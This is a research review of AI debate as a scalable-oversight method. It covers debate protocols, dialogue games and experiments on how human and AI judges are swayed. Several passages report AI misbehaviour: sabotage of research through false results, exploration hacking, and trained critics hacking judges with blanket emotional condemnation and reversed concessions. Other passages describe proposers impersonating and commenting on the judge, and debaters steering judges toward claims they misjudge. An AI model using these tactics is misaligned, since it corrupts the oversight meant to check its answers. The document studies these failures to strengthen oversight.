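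4. Alice picks a subclaim, and the debaters repeat steps 2 and 3 for it. The possible payments grow by a factor of ρ each round.
5. After d levels, a person judges the last claim, and Alice is paid according to how well she predicted the direction of Bob's error.

Suppose Alice's claim depends on ten subclaims all being true, and one is false, but nobody can tell which. Bob says that exactly one is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one. He therefore gives each subclaim a 90% chance of being true and the whole claim no chance. Alice now has to pick a subclaim that he has misjudged. She will probably pick a true one, for which his estimate is only 10 percentage points too low. If she obfuscates again at the next level, his error shrinks to about one point, so her reward is very small.

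The same strategy can hurt an honest Alice. If all ten subclaims are true, a dishonest Bob can say that exactly one of them is false. His probability for each subclaim is then off by only 10 percentage points, but he is completely wrong about the conclusion. To rule this out, the protocol requires arguments to be stable. An argument is ρ-stable if, for every ε, the conclusion has at most a ρε chance of changing when each subclaim has at most an ε chance of differing from its true value. An argument that needs all ten subclaims has ρ = 10. If the conclusion needs only a majority of the subclaims and two thirds of them are true, ρ is 4.

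The definition in an earlier version of the paper used conditional probabilities, which made the main theorem wrong. Chen, Li and Xun found and corrected the error, and joined the paper as authors.

The corrected theorem has two parts. If Alice can answer every subclaim correctly and her argument is stable, honesty earns her an expected score of at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on nearly all questions, whatever Bob does. And for every strategy Alice might use, there is a Bob with comparable computing power who holds her average score to about

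(share of questions she answers correctly) / ρ^(d+1).

Wrong answers therefore lower her score. Stability matters only for the first part. If Alice has no stable argument for a true answer, the protocol rejects that answer. Instability therefore makes debate less useful but doesn't lead the protocol to accept false answers.

The equilibrium is a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which Alice commits to a strategy first and Bob then responds as well as he can, so his best estimates depend on her strategy. The guarantee holds on average over many questions, not for each one.

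A suitable Bob may be hard to find. The proof shows that he exists by repeatedly correcting his estimates against the true answers. A trainer doesn't have those answers, so training would have to find him some other way. The bound on his computation also includes a factor of q × 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims. This factor is 128 for two subclaims and about 10 billion for ten.

### Checking how sensitive an argument is

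In 2026, Li, Xun, Chen and Brown-Cohen published a simpler protocol for the same class of problems in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*. It works like this:

1. Alice answers the question.
2. She splits her claim into q subclaims and says which are true. Under a rule that everyone has agreed on beforehand, these answers must imply her claim, or she loses immediately.
3. Bob works out how sensitive the argument is to errors in the subclaims. If it exceeds a fixed limit, Alice loses.
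4. Otherwise, Bob picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities that depend on the structure of the argument. The debaters repeat steps 2 to 4 for that subclaim.
5. After d levels, a person judges the last claim. Alice wins if her answer to it was correct.

In the paper's example, an AI agent defends a statistical assumption in a research project. Everyone agrees that the assumption is justified if most published papers on the topic support it. Alice lists two thirds of the papers as supportive. If the assumption is unjustified, at most half of the papers support it, so she must have wrongly listed at least 2/3 − 1/2 = 1/6 of all the papers. If Bob picks a paper from her list at random, his chance of finding a false claim is at least (1/6)/(2/3) = 1/4.

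Now suppose Alice says that 50 out of 99 papers support the assumption. One false claim is then enough to reverse the majority. Bob's chance of picking it is only 1/50, and he would have to check all 50 papers to be sure. The table gives exact figures for 99 papers.

| Papers Alice lists as supportive | Fewest false listings if her conclusion is wrong | Bob's chance of picking one | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
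| 50 | 1 | 2% | 50 |
| 55 | 6 | 11% | 9.2 |
| 66 | 17 | 26% | 3.9 |
| 99 | 50 | 51% | 2.0 |

The last column is the fractional block sensitivity, ρ, which is equivalent to the measure of stability in prover-estimator debate. A set of subclaims is a sensitive block if reversing Alice's answers to exactly those subclaims would change the conclusion. Each subclaim i gets a weight tᵢ ≥ 0, and the weights in every sensitive block must add up to at least 1. ρ is the smallest total weight across all subclaims that meets these conditions.

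Bob picks subclaim i, which has weight tᵢ, with probability tᵢ/ρ. If Alice's conclusion is wrong, correcting all her wrong answers would change it, so those answers form a sensitive block. Their weights add up to at least 1, so Bob picks one of them with probability at least 1/ρ.

The weights are useful when some subclaims matter more than others. Suppose a drug deserves approval if it is safe and most of nine trials show a benefit, and Alice claims that it is safe and that all nine trials show a benefit. One false claim is enough to reverse the conclusion if it is about safety, but five are needed if they are about trials. The best weights are 1 for safety and 1/5 for each trial, so ρ = 1 + 9/5 = 2.8. Bob checks safety 36% of the time and each trial 7% of the time. His chance of catching a wrong conclusion is then at least 36%, whichever error Alice made. If he picked all ten subclaims equally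 often, he would catch a false claim about safety only 10% of the time.

### The cost of going deeper

If Alice's original answer is wrong, the chance that the next claim is also wrong is at least 1/ρ at every level, so after d levels Bob catches her with probability at least 1/ρ^d. With ρ = 4 and five levels, that minimum is 1 in 4⁵, or 1 in 1,024. At that rate, it takes about 3,070 debates to catch her with 95% probability. An honest Alice would win all of them.

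Checking the whole argument would take far longer, because if every claim has 99 subclaims, there are 99⁵ final claims, or about 9.5 billion. The saving depends on Alice having a comfortable majority at every level. If she always claimed 50 out of 99, ρ would be 50, and Bob's chance of catching her could be as low as 1 in 50⁵, or 1 in 312.5 million.

Honesty is again a dominant strategy for both debaters, as in doubly-efficient debate, and the guarantee applies to each question separately. Li and colleagues expect such a guarantee to make training more stable and tractable than a Stackelberg equilibrium would. Bob doesn't need to know which subclaims are false, only how the conclusion depends on them. A program could do everything the theorem requires of him. A more knowledgeable Bob could go straight to a claim that looks weak, but an honest Alice would still win whichever subclaim he picked.

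Li and colleagues also prove a matching lower bound. If an argument has d levels, every step has sensitivity at least ρ, and no two final claims concern the same question, then any method that is right with probability 1 − ε must consult human judgement at least (1 − 2ε)ρ^d times. For ρ = 4, five levels and an error rate of 10%, that is 820 times. The count includes Bob's own predictions of what people would say, so the bound doesn't contradict doubly-efficient debate, where the judge asks few questions but Bob checks everything. The bound holds even if Bob is honest and can see the entire argument.

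The lower bound treats human judgement as a black box that can be queried but not inspected. Stronger protocols would be possible if the judge were a known program, which a human judge is not. Additional structure might still help. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) presents a method that needs no opponent. One condition under which it works is that the result survives errors in a small fraction of the human judgements. This is a special case of low sensitivity in which Bob could give every judgement the same weight.

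Mathematical proofs are the hardest case because one false step can ruin them. If a conclusion needs all q of its premises, then ρ equals q and random checking saves no work. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could write machine-checkable proofs for mathematical subclaims and keep prover-estimator debate for conclusions that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

Low sensitivity doesn't show that the agreed rule is good. If most published papers on a topic share the same mistake, Alice can report their findings correctly and still win with a false conclusion. Someone has to check that the subclaims, if true, would establish the claim.

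### The protocols as dialogue games

In the notation of dialogue games, Alice's move is "φ since S", and it commits her to an answer for every premise in S. When Bob picks a premise, he asks "why?". The protocols differ in who chooses the premise and in what Bob has to know:

| Protocol | Who picks the next premise | What an honest Bob needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 debate | Bob | which part is false |
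| Doubly-efficient | Bob | which written step is false |
| Prover-estimator | Alice | how likely each part is to be true |
| Sensitivity check | Bob, at random | how the conclusion depends on the parts |

The sensitivity check has no counterpart among Prakken's moves. Bob objects that Alice's argument leaves too little room for error, without attacking a premise or arguing for the opposite conclusion. He may even accept that the premises imply the claim. In effect, Alice has to meet a burden of production by presenting an argument that would still hold despite a few mistakes, before anyone examines its content.

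Asking about only one premise per level also prevents filibustering. In a ten-level argument with two premises per claim, Bob gets ten challenges instead of 1,023. But if every premise is necessary, ρ is 2 and his chance of reaching a single false premise on the last level may be only 1 in 1,024 (2¹⁰). The rule keeps each debate short, but the designer has to run more debates.

The comparison with dialogue games starts to fail here, because one exchange in a dialogue game is supposed to settle the dispute. In the sensitivity protocol with ρ = 4 and five levels, a dishonest Alice may win 99.9% of her debates, so a single win is almost no evidence that she is right. Only the average over many debates distinguishes her from an honest Alice.

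Bob also cannot make a case of his own. When Olga said that the car's high speed made it unsafe, she introduced a consideration Paul had left out. In the sensitivity protocol, Bob can only test the premises Alice supplies, and the agreed rule has to allow for exceptions in advance. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that their prover-estimator protocol lacks the 2018 game's structure of argument and counterargument, and hope that later protocols can combine the two.

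The complexity theorems assume that every subclaim has a correct answer, which ultimately comes from human judgement. Prakken's results concern what follows from the arguments the players have stated, whether or not their premises are true. The complexity theorems therefore give a stronger guarantee, but only if the human judgements are right.

### What the safety case assumes about people

A developer would need more than a theorem to show that a system trained by debate is safe. Buhl and colleagues sketch what else it would need in the form of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. In their setting, an AI company uses an AI system for its own research, on tasks that would take people 5 to 15 days. The danger is that the system sabotages the research, for example by producing false results. The developer has to defend four claims:

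- Training has brought the system close to an equilibrium of the debate game.
- Near such an equilibrium, the system gives wrong answers in at most a small, known share of cases.
- Further training during use keeps the error rate from rising much.
- Errors at that rate cannot cause unacceptable harm.

The theorems about debate mainly support the second claim. The first claim could fail through exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying a strategy that would earn a high reward, so that training never reinforces it. For example, a debater might never use a good counterargument that it doesn't want people to see. Buhl and colleagues say that nobody yet knows how to rule this out reliably.

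They also assume "good human input", meaning that the people who judge the final claims, or the models that imitate them, reward correct answers reliably enough across the questions they are asked in the debates. Partly for this reason, the sketch covers only research questions that don't involve value judgements, where they expect people to have fewer systematic biases.

The assumption is demanding because deep debates rarely expose a false claim. Suppose people misjudge 1% of final claims at random, with ρ = 4 and five levels. An honest Alice then loses 1% of her debates, and a dishonest one may lose only 1.1%. In 3,070 debates, that is about 31 losses compared with 34, too small a difference to tell them apart. Telling them apart reliably would take more than 100,000 debates, and the errors would have to be independent.

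Running more debates would not average out systematic errors. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether doubly-efficient debate can be extended to people who are consistently wrong about some questions. The debaters also influence which questions people see. Alice writes the subclaims in the sensitivity protocol, and in prover-estimator debate she also chooses which one to pursue. If people tend to misjudge a certain kind of claim in her favour, training will reward her for steering debates towards it. People could therefore be wrong much more often in debates than on ordinary questions.

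## How judges respond to rhetoric

A debater can exploit a judge's errors by steering the debate towards claims that people misjudge. It can also keep the same claims and change how it presents them, for example by writing more or sounding more certain.

For testing, rhetoric is a change in presentation that alters the verdict without altering the arguments or the evidence. This includes changes in tone, length, vocabulary and the order of points. It excludes a debater's choice of which true facts to reveal, because that changes the evidence. Rhetoric can be useful, as when a clearer explanation helps a judge follow a correct proof. But if it helps false answers as much as true ones, training will reward presentation at the expense of accuracy.

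*Models of Humans for Adjudicating AI Debate*, a research project on how people judge debates, tests for this kind of influence by moving the same advantage from one side of the debate to the other and checking whether the winner changes. A judge who responded only to content would give the same verdict both times.

It is hard to tell from verdicts alone whether rhetoric or good argument persuaded a judge. Legal Futures' *Groundbreaking test finds AI judges "too persuadable"* describes mock trials in which an AI prosecutor and an AI defence argued before AI judges. Across 20 systems, stronger advocate models won between 58% and 71% of cases on average. That might be a weakness in the judges, but a stronger model may also find better arguments, which a trial is supposed to reward.

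### What a dialogue game ignores

A dialogue game computes the winner of a debate using only the moves, what each move answers, and which arguments defeat which. If two transcripts match in all of these, they must have the same winner, however different they sound. In AI debate, the judge reads the transcript itself. Rhetoric has affected the judge when two such transcripts receive different verdicts.

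Suppose Olga had described the faulty airbags in frightening detail. In Prakken's system, her argument would still be "out" once Paul had replied that newspapers are unreliable on technical matters. A judge reading the same exchange might remember her description and forget Paul's reply.

Wording can still affect how someone translates prose into moves and which of two conflicting arguments they judge stronger. But people can see from the record which comparison decided the result, and check it. A single verdict on three rounds of prose gives them much less to check.

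AI judges respond to features that no dialogue game would record. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) tested this outside debate, using LLMBar, a benchmark for AI judges. The smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B, changed its verdict in 32% of cases when the position of the answers changed, compared with 12% to 15% for stronger models from MiniMax. The study also tested for bias towards length by padding answers with a fixed, harmless string of text. Its measure of this bias was 0.547 for the smallest model and about 0.13 for the MiniMax models. Better judges were less biased on both tests, but even the MiniMax models showed some bias.

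A judge that treats criticism as testimony, taking the critic's word instead of checking the claim, is especially easy to sway with rhetoric because it has little to go on besides the critic's manner. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a post about proposer-critic experiments on code and logic, recommends testing whether a judge does this before using its verdicts as rewards.

### Persuading within the rules

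Pragma-dialectics, a theory of argument that Frans van Eemeren and Rob Grootendorst developed at the University of Amsterdam, offers a way to separate fair persuasion from foul play. Its ideal is a critical discussion, in which two parties try to resolve a difference of opinion reasonably. They establish that they disagree, agree on rules and starting points, argue, and then assess how far they have resolved the disagreement. Ten rules govern the discussion, and the theory treats every violation as a fallacy. Five of them apply to problems that arise in AI debate:

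| Rule | What it requires | Example of a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Burden of proof | A party must defend its standpoint if asked | A critic calls a solution wrong but won't say where |
| Standpoint | An attack must concern the standpoint the other party actually advanced | A debater refutes a claim its opponent never made |
| Starting point | A party may not pass off a premise as agreed, or deny one that is | A debater treats an unanswered claim as common ground |
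| Closure | A party whose defence fails must retract its standpoint, and one that faces a conclusive defence must retract its doubt | A debater keeps asserting an answer after its defence has collapsed |
| Usage | Parties must write clearly and interpret each other carefully | A debater uses "between 5 and 10" in two senses |

In pragma-dialectics, persuasive writing is fair unless it breaks a rule. Van Eemeren and Peter Houtlosser later added the idea of strategic manoeuvring, which means trying to win while keeping to the rules. A speaker may choose which available points to stress, adapt them to the audience and phrase them effectively.

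The rules are written for parties who want to resolve their disagreement, whereas AI debaters compete to win. Some experimental protocols even forbid debaters to concede their assigned answers, so a debater whose defence fails has to break the closure rule. In other protocols, the judge or a third model would have to enforce the rules.

Enforcing the ten pragma-dialectical rules would still leave room for much rhetoric. Debaters break none of the rules by speaking first or writing at greater length, so they can gain an unpenalised advantage if a judge favours longer speeches. A designer would have to deal with such effects through word limits, speaking order or the choice of judge.

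### Critics that learn to condemn everything

Debaters can learn during training to exploit a judge that rewards unfair criticism. Carro and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Wells and colleagues in which debate training raised accuracy in mathematics, but the debaters also learned to hack the judge.

Wells and colleagues used the harder problems from MATH, a collection of competition questions. The debaters were copies of Qwen3-30B-A3B Instruct. The judge was a weaker model, Llama 3.1 8B, or, in a second set of runs, the same Qwen model as the debaters. Training updated the debaters but not the judge. The study compared four ways of training:

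| Training method | Who writes | What determines the reward |
|---|---|---|
| True answers | proposer | whether the answer is correct |
| Consultancy | proposer | the judge's verdict on the solution |
| Short debate | proposer, critic | the judge's verdict after both speeches |
| Long debate | proposer, critic, proposer, critic | the judge's verdict after all four speeches |

The consultant here argued for its own solution rather than one assigned by coin toss. Wells and colleagues expected training on true answers to work best, followed by debate and then consultancy.

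The proposer's accuracy on new problems rose in every run. The four methods finished in the expected order with the Llama judge but performed similarly with the Qwen judge. The Qwen judge distinguished correct solutions from incorrect ones almost perfectly at the start, which left little room for a critic to improve its judgments.

In the long debates with the Llama judge, the share of correct verdicts fell steeply after the first 50 training steps, mainly because the judge rejected more and more correct solutions. The same happened with the Qwen judge, but more slowly and to a lesser extent.

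Transcripts showed that this happened because the critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotional language, whether or not it had found a mistake. In the long debates, it also learned to say at first that the proposal "appears correct" and then denounce it in its final speech. A commitment store would have recorded the first statement as a concession and exposed the reversal.

Wells and colleagues blame two features of the protocol. The critic gains whenever the judge rejects a solution and gets no reward for being honest about a correct one. The critic also speaks last in both formats, so the proposer cannot answer its final attack. They suggest rule changes that might remove these incentives, but warn that other failures could then appear.

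Speaking last is probably not the whole explanation. Kenton and colleagues trained debaters against a deliberately weakened judge and gave the proposer a rebuttal after the critic's speech. With the rebuttal, the weakened judge was nearly as accurate as a standard judge without one. But the agreement between its verdicts and the truth still declined during training, about as fast as with the standard judge.

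#### Why the proposer still improved

The proposer can improve even when the judge rejects most of its correct answers, as long as the judge accepts correct answers more often than wrong ones. This is because the proposer attempts each problem eight times, and training compares the reward for each attempt with the average of the eight.

Suppose the judge at first accepts 80% of correct solutions and 20% of wrong ones, but accepts only 15% and 5% after the critic becomes more aggressive. The judge is still three times as likely to accept a correct solution as a wrong one. But if the proposer makes eight attempts at a problem and four are correct, there is now a 43% chance that the judge rejects all eight, in which case the proposer learns nothing from that problem. If the critic became so persuasive that the judge accepted correct and wrong solutions at the same low rate, the proposer would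 stop learning altogether.

Wells and colleagues suggest bad verdicts might be tolerable if people intend to use only the proposer's answers after training. This defence is reasonable for a mathematics tutor whose solutions keep improving, but weaker for a system that will also review other people's work, because self-play has trained the same model to write unfounded criticism.

#### How much the study can show

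The published plots show a single run of each method on one set of problems. Wells and colleagues spent more effort improving the debate prompts than the consultancy prompts, so the comparison may favor debate. They also did not run a control in which the critic does not learn. They mention forthcoming work by another team suggesting that such a critic may do better than a trained one in similar settings. If so, the proposer's improvement may not come from competition between two learning debaters.

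It is also unclear how much of the critics' success came from emotional language. Wells and colleagues think this language swayed the weak judge. But the critics also complained that solutions were "not sufficient as a proof", which is a stricter test than whether the answer is correct. The judge could have rejected good solutions because it applied that standard. Testing the judge on the same critiques rewritten in neutral language would show how much the tone contributed.

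Removing the critic is not a safe alternative. When Kenton and colleagues trained a proposer alone against the weakened judge, it learned to use impersonation and to comment on the judging, such as by writing "The judge is convinced". That comment is irrelevant to a mathematics problem, so any votes gained from it are due to rhetoric.

*quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments 2* found a similar benefit from having an opponent in a much simpler setting, where agents selected parts of images to show a judge. When the judge could not learn, consultancy became less accurate as the agents became more capable, while debate's accuracy stayed about the same. But debate barely did better than combining several of the judge's own readings of randomly chosen parts. The study concludes that the opponent mostly limited reward hacking and did little to help the judge solve harder problems.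 When the judge was trained too, debate was about as effective as consultancy.

### Detective stories with a known culprit

Human judges respond to presentation too. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) ran a version of the swap test on detective stories with known solutions. One AI debater accused the real culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. Each gave an introduction, an argument for its accusation and a rebuttal. Both could use any fact in the story but could not invent evidence.

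For each of four stories, the researchers wrote one plain debate and 16 altered ones, making 68 debates. Each altered debate changed one side's arguments and rebuttal to exploit one of four biases. Half the alterations helped the side accusing the culprit and half helped its opponent. The analysis covers 369 people, who each read one debate and chose a suspect, with a small bonus for choosing correctly.

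Across all four biases, the alterations moved verdicts towards the altered side by 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). Judges chose the side that spoke first 67% of the time when it had the altered speeches and 50% of the time when its opponent did. The reported effect is half of this difference of about 17 points.

| Bias | What changed in one side's speeches | Shift towards that side |
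|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | where known information appeared | 9.2 points |
| Overlooking fallacies | faulty reasoning added | 7.1 points |
| Jargon | more technical or legal-sounding language | 7.2 points |
| Verbosity | longer speeches, with an extra supporting reason | 11.1 points |

The combined effect is well supported, but none of the four shifts was statistically significant on its own, and the study found no evidence that they differed in size.

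Of these changes, those in jargon and order come closest to the narrow definition of rhetoric, because they left the planned arguments and evidence unchanged. The longer speeches contained an additional reason, so a judge might have had some grounds for preferring them. The fallacies changed the reasoning and are the clearest violations of pragma-dialectical rules. For instance, a straw man breaks the standpoint rule, and begging the question breaks the starting point rule. A referee who enforced those rules might catch the fallacies but would have no reason to object to the longer speeches.

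#### What the debates left out

Liu and colleagues first had six AI models judge each altered debate, and kept the debate only if at least one model moved towards the altered side and none moved away. These models served only to screen debates, so the results don't measure how susceptible AI judges are in general. The 8.6-point estimate applies to alterations that had already worked on at least one AI judge, rather than to typical changes of style. This selection makes the experiment more relevant to training, which also reinforces whatever works on the judge.

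The researchers rewrote one side's speeches but left the other side's unchanged, so the opponent was still answering the original speeches. A live opponent could have pointed out a fallacy or translated the jargon. The experiment is therefore more a test of whether people resist these techniques unaided than of whether debate can correct for them.

Judges who noticed the bias seemed to resist it better. The 88 judges who correctly identified the altered side chose it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. This suggests that an opponent who pointed out the bias might help judges resist it. But the researchers asked about bias only after the verdict, to avoid prompting judges to look for it. Some judges may have called a side biased because they had already decided against it.

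Judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Liu and colleagues attribute this gap to speaking order, but each story was run in only one order. The culprit's accuser spoke first in two stories and second in the other two, so the gap could also arise because the two stories in which it spoke first were easier. Running each story in both orders would distinguish these explanations.

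If the two groups were about equal in size, judges were right only about 52% of the time overall. They evidently found the cases hard, and presentation has more influence when a judge finds the evidence evenly balanced. Judges who cited physical evidence to explain their verdicts were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for those who gave other explanations. Liu and colleagues suggest testing whether judges do better when someone points them to such evidence.

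Even a modest shift could matter in training. If an honest debater would win 60% of debates against a plain opponent, losing 8.6 points would reduce that to about 51%. The honest debater could recover by using the same techniques, but then both debaters would be learning to exploit the judge. In the experiment, debaters were instructed to use these techniques, and the techniques were not tailored to individual readers, so the results cannot show how often training would produce them or how strong they might become.

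### Errors that judges share

According to Carro and colleagues, Voudouris, Witte and Akata argue in *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (2026) that systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win, and that diverse juries might reduce the risk. They also stress that a judge's average accuracy is the wrong measure, because a protocol has to withstand the worst claims that a dishonest debater can steer the debate towards.

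Suppose a judge is wrong about 1% of claims, and a dishonest debater can choose which of 200 claims the debate ends on. If the errors are independent, there is an 87% chance that the judge is wrong about at least one of the 200. A debater that has learned which claims the judge gets wrong can steer the debate to one of them, so a judge who is 99% accurate on average may decide most of these debates wrongly.

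If three judges replace the one, and each independently misjudges a random 1% of claims, a majority will misjudge a given claim about 0.03% of the time. The chance that the debater can find such a claim among the 200 then falls to about 6%. But if all three judges make the same mistakes, the chance remains 87%.

This is the case for diversity, but it also shows the main risk, that jurors may share biases. If seven jurors each independently have a 60% chance of falling for the same kind of claim, a majority will fall for it 71% of the time, which makes the jury worse than a single juror.

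AI judges often do share their mistakes. *SLMJury* (2026) gives a formula for the variance of the error in a panel's vote. With K judges, an error rate of ε for each and an average correlation of ρ between their errors, the variance is

ε(1 − ε)[1 + (K − 1)ρ] / K.

Dividing K by 1 + (K − 1)ρ therefore gives the number of independent judges that would reduce the variance by the same amount. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* estimated correlations of 0.66 to 0.71 for juries drawn from one MiniMax model and 0.94 to 0.97 for juries drawn from one Qwen3 model. At a correlation of 0.7, seven judges are equivalent to about 1.3 independent ones, and even an unlimited number would be equivalent to only about 1.4. Mixing models doesn't guarantee independence. In *SLMJury*, the best jury of three different models was right 89.61% of the time, only 0.06 percentage points more than the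 best single model.

Voudouris and colleagues leave open several questions about jury design, including whether jurors should deliberate, whether people and AI models should serve on the same jury, and how well jurors' confidence matches their accuracy. Carro and colleagues' first tests of such panels gave mixed results. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, proposes research on giving more weight to confident judges. The weighting would help only if confidence is a good sign of accuracy, and persuasion can weaken that link. In Carro and colleagues' experiment, consultancy made people more confident but no more accurate.

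Besides using a jury, a designer can change what the judges have to decide. UK AISI's *dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* treats debate as a shortcut for a much larger process, impractical to run in full, in which people answer all the smallest questions. Even a perfect debate would reproduce those people's systematic errors, so the designer has to improve the larger process, for example by including counterarguments, choosing more carefully when to consult people, or training the judges better.

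## What debate experiments show about the rules

Most experiments compare debate as a whole with an alternative, such as consultancy or a judge working alone. They can show whether debate helped the judge, but often not which rule made the difference, because the procedures usually differ in several rules at once.

### Seven experiments as dialogue games

The first experiments asked people questions about short stories. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, gave judges 90 seconds with a story and one written argument for each of two answers. The same team added counter-arguments in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022). Later experiments by Michael and colleagues and by Khan and colleagues hid the story from the judge.

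Later experiments used other subjects. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) used disputed claims about COVID-19, and Carro and colleagues used little-known developments in science and technology. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal) used programming problems and logic puzzles, and Kenton and colleagues used mathematics.

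| Experiment | Positions | Concession | Turn order | Judge's questions | Evidence hidden from judge | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish, two-turn | assigned | no provision | arguments, then counter-arguments | no | partly, through a time limit | an answer with a confidence level, or none |
| Michael | assigned | no provision | openings together, then in turn | yes | yes, except quotations | a probability, when the judge chooses to stop |
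| Khan | assigned | discouraged | together | in one version | yes, except quotations | one of two answers |
| Rahman | assigned | no provision | A, B, then judge | yes | debaters receive reference sources | true or false, with confidence |
| Carro | assigned | forbidden | together | no | no | one of two statements, with confidence |
| Elasky | chosen | critic may agree at the start, but nobody may switch later | answer first, then speeches together | no | no | answer correct or incorrect |
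| Kenton | chosen | allowed, but costs the critic reward | proposer, critic, sometimes proposer again | no | no | eight votes on whether the answer is correct |

None of the seven keeps a commitment store, makes a debater answer its opponent's challenges, or restricts replies to relevant ones. Anthropic (2023) described a design that deliberately left out such structure. The debate was a single linear transcript with no tree of arguments, and the judge did not have to focus on one crux. Anthropic expected this to make the process less brittle, but also expected that some questions would take enormous resources to resolve and that others would perhaps be impossible to resolve.

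### Debates about a hidden story

When judges could consult the story briefly, arguments did not help them. In the single-turn study, judges were most accurate when they had the story and a few selected passages, and adding the arguments did not clearly improve their accuracy. In the two-turn study, judges answered 74.8% of questions correctly without arguments and 72.2% with arguments and counter-arguments, which is not a significant difference.

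Debate did better than consultancy when the story was hidden from judges. In Michael and colleagues' experiment, which used human debaters and judges, the judges were right 84% of the time after debates and 74% after consultancies. In Khan and colleagues' experiment, which used AI debaters, human judges were right 88% of the time after debates and 78% after consultancies, while AI judges were right 76% and 54% of the time. Selecting more persuasive arguments made judges more accurate in debates and less accurate in consultancies.

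In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) then trained the debaters, again on stories that the judge could see only through quotations. One of the co-authors says in a talk, *Empirical Progress on Debate*, that debate was the only method they tested in which stronger debaters made judges significantly more accurate. The team also trained a calibrated judge, because in about 90% of cases the AI judge in an earlier experiment had believed whichever consultant it heard.

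In these experiments, verified quotations act as a fixed context of undisputed facts. All players in Prakken's dialogue games have the whole context, but here the debaters decide which parts the judge sees. In Michael and colleagues' debates, each turn could quote up to 250 characters, so one round revealed at most about 1.8% of an average story.

This makes the results hard to interpret. Debate may help because the debaters expose each other's bad reasoning, or because together they quote the relevant passages. The single-turn study supports the second explanation, since selected passages helped its judges and arguments did not. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* also supports it. That study included mathematics, coding and logic problems that the judge could read in full, and on those, debate had a smaller advantage over consultancy and did not consistently beat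 a judge who answered alone.

The amount of evidence can't fully explain debate's advantage over consultancy. Michael and colleagues' debates used 61% as much quoted text as the consultancies and still produced more correct verdicts. The choice of passages could explain this, because an opponent has a reason to quote whatever a dishonest expert leaves out. In 52% of the judges' mistakes in consultancy, the consultant had obscured the relevant evidence. An opponent who fills such gaps is valuable when the judge can't read the source, but may add much less when the judge can read it all but can't follow it.

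The same experiment also bears on when a debate should end. The judge could request another round, with a penalty equivalent to giving the correct answer a probability of 77% instead of 80%. In a third of the mistaken verdicts, the judge had stopped after a single round or immediately after switching sides, so the debaters could not respond to the judge's final reasoning. Requiring another round after the judge switches sides would target those mistakes.

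### When a critic helps a judge

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal let the judge see everything, including the problem and the proposed answer. The proposer solved the problem, and the critic decided whether it agreed with the solution before either made a speech. The proposer then argued for its solution, and the judge classified the solution as correct or incorrect. They compared this debate with an open consultancy, in which the proposer defended the same solution without a critic.

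They scored the judge by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising correct answers and recognising wrong ones, so a judge that accepts everything scores badly even if most answers are correct. They also reviewed transcripts of correct verdicts to see how often the judge had checked the solution for itself.

| Task | Debater and judge | Gain from debate, in points | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
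|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Logic | Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

The first three gains are statistically significant and the last two are not. With a simpler prompt for the judge, the first gain fell to 7.3 points, because the judge did better in consultancy. This is why the range for the pairings where debate helped is 7 to 16 points.

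Elasky and colleagues give two conditions for a gain from adding a critic. The critic must classify answers better than the judge does from the problem and answer alone, and the judge must check the critic's objection rather than summarise it as testimony. When both conditions held, the judge's score came within three points of the critic's. In the other two pairings, the critic was not meaningfully better than the judge, and the judge checked much less once it had a critic.

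A critic's skill at checking answers is only useful to a judge that doesn't already have it. In every pairing, the debaters were better at checking answers than at finding them. They could solve 60% to 74% of the problems and classified 76% to 91% of answers correctly. Two of the pairings still gained nothing, so this advantage isn't enough on its own.

Debate's main benefit was that judges accepted fewer wrong answers. In the three successful pairings, the judge's rate of accepting wrong answers fell by 7.3 to 10 percentage points, while its rate of rejecting correct ones stayed about the same. Opus 4.5 was a partial exception. It had been too reluctant to accept answers, and the largest change in its verdicts was an increase in correct answers accepted. On the programming problems, adding a second consultant still produced worse results than debate, so the extra computation does not explain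 the gain there.

Five pairings are too few to establish a general law. Neither condition held in the two unsuccessful pairings, so the experiment can't show whether a judge that checks carefully would benefit from a critic no better than itself, or whether a careless judge would benefit from an excellent one. The format also differs from the 2018 game because the critic may agree with the proposer and both can win. When a commenter on *When does debate help a weak judge?* objected that this sounded like "a scaffolded grader", the researchers accepted that it was not adversarial. Their result therefore supports independent checking, whether or not the critic and proposer are rivals.

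### Adding another turn

Experimenters have isolated the effect of the number of turns better than that of any other rule. When Elasky and colleagues removed the rebuttals, leaving only the opening speeches, the judge's score did not measurably change. In the three successful pairings, the judge reached the same verdict with and without rebuttals 94% to 99% of the time.

In preliminary training runs, Kenton and colleagues found no advantage from adding a rebuttal with their standard judge. When they weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting it to fewer than 50 words, adding a critic improved the proposer's final accuracy, and adding a rebuttal improved it further. Presumably, a judge benefits more from what the debaters write when it can't work through the problem itself.

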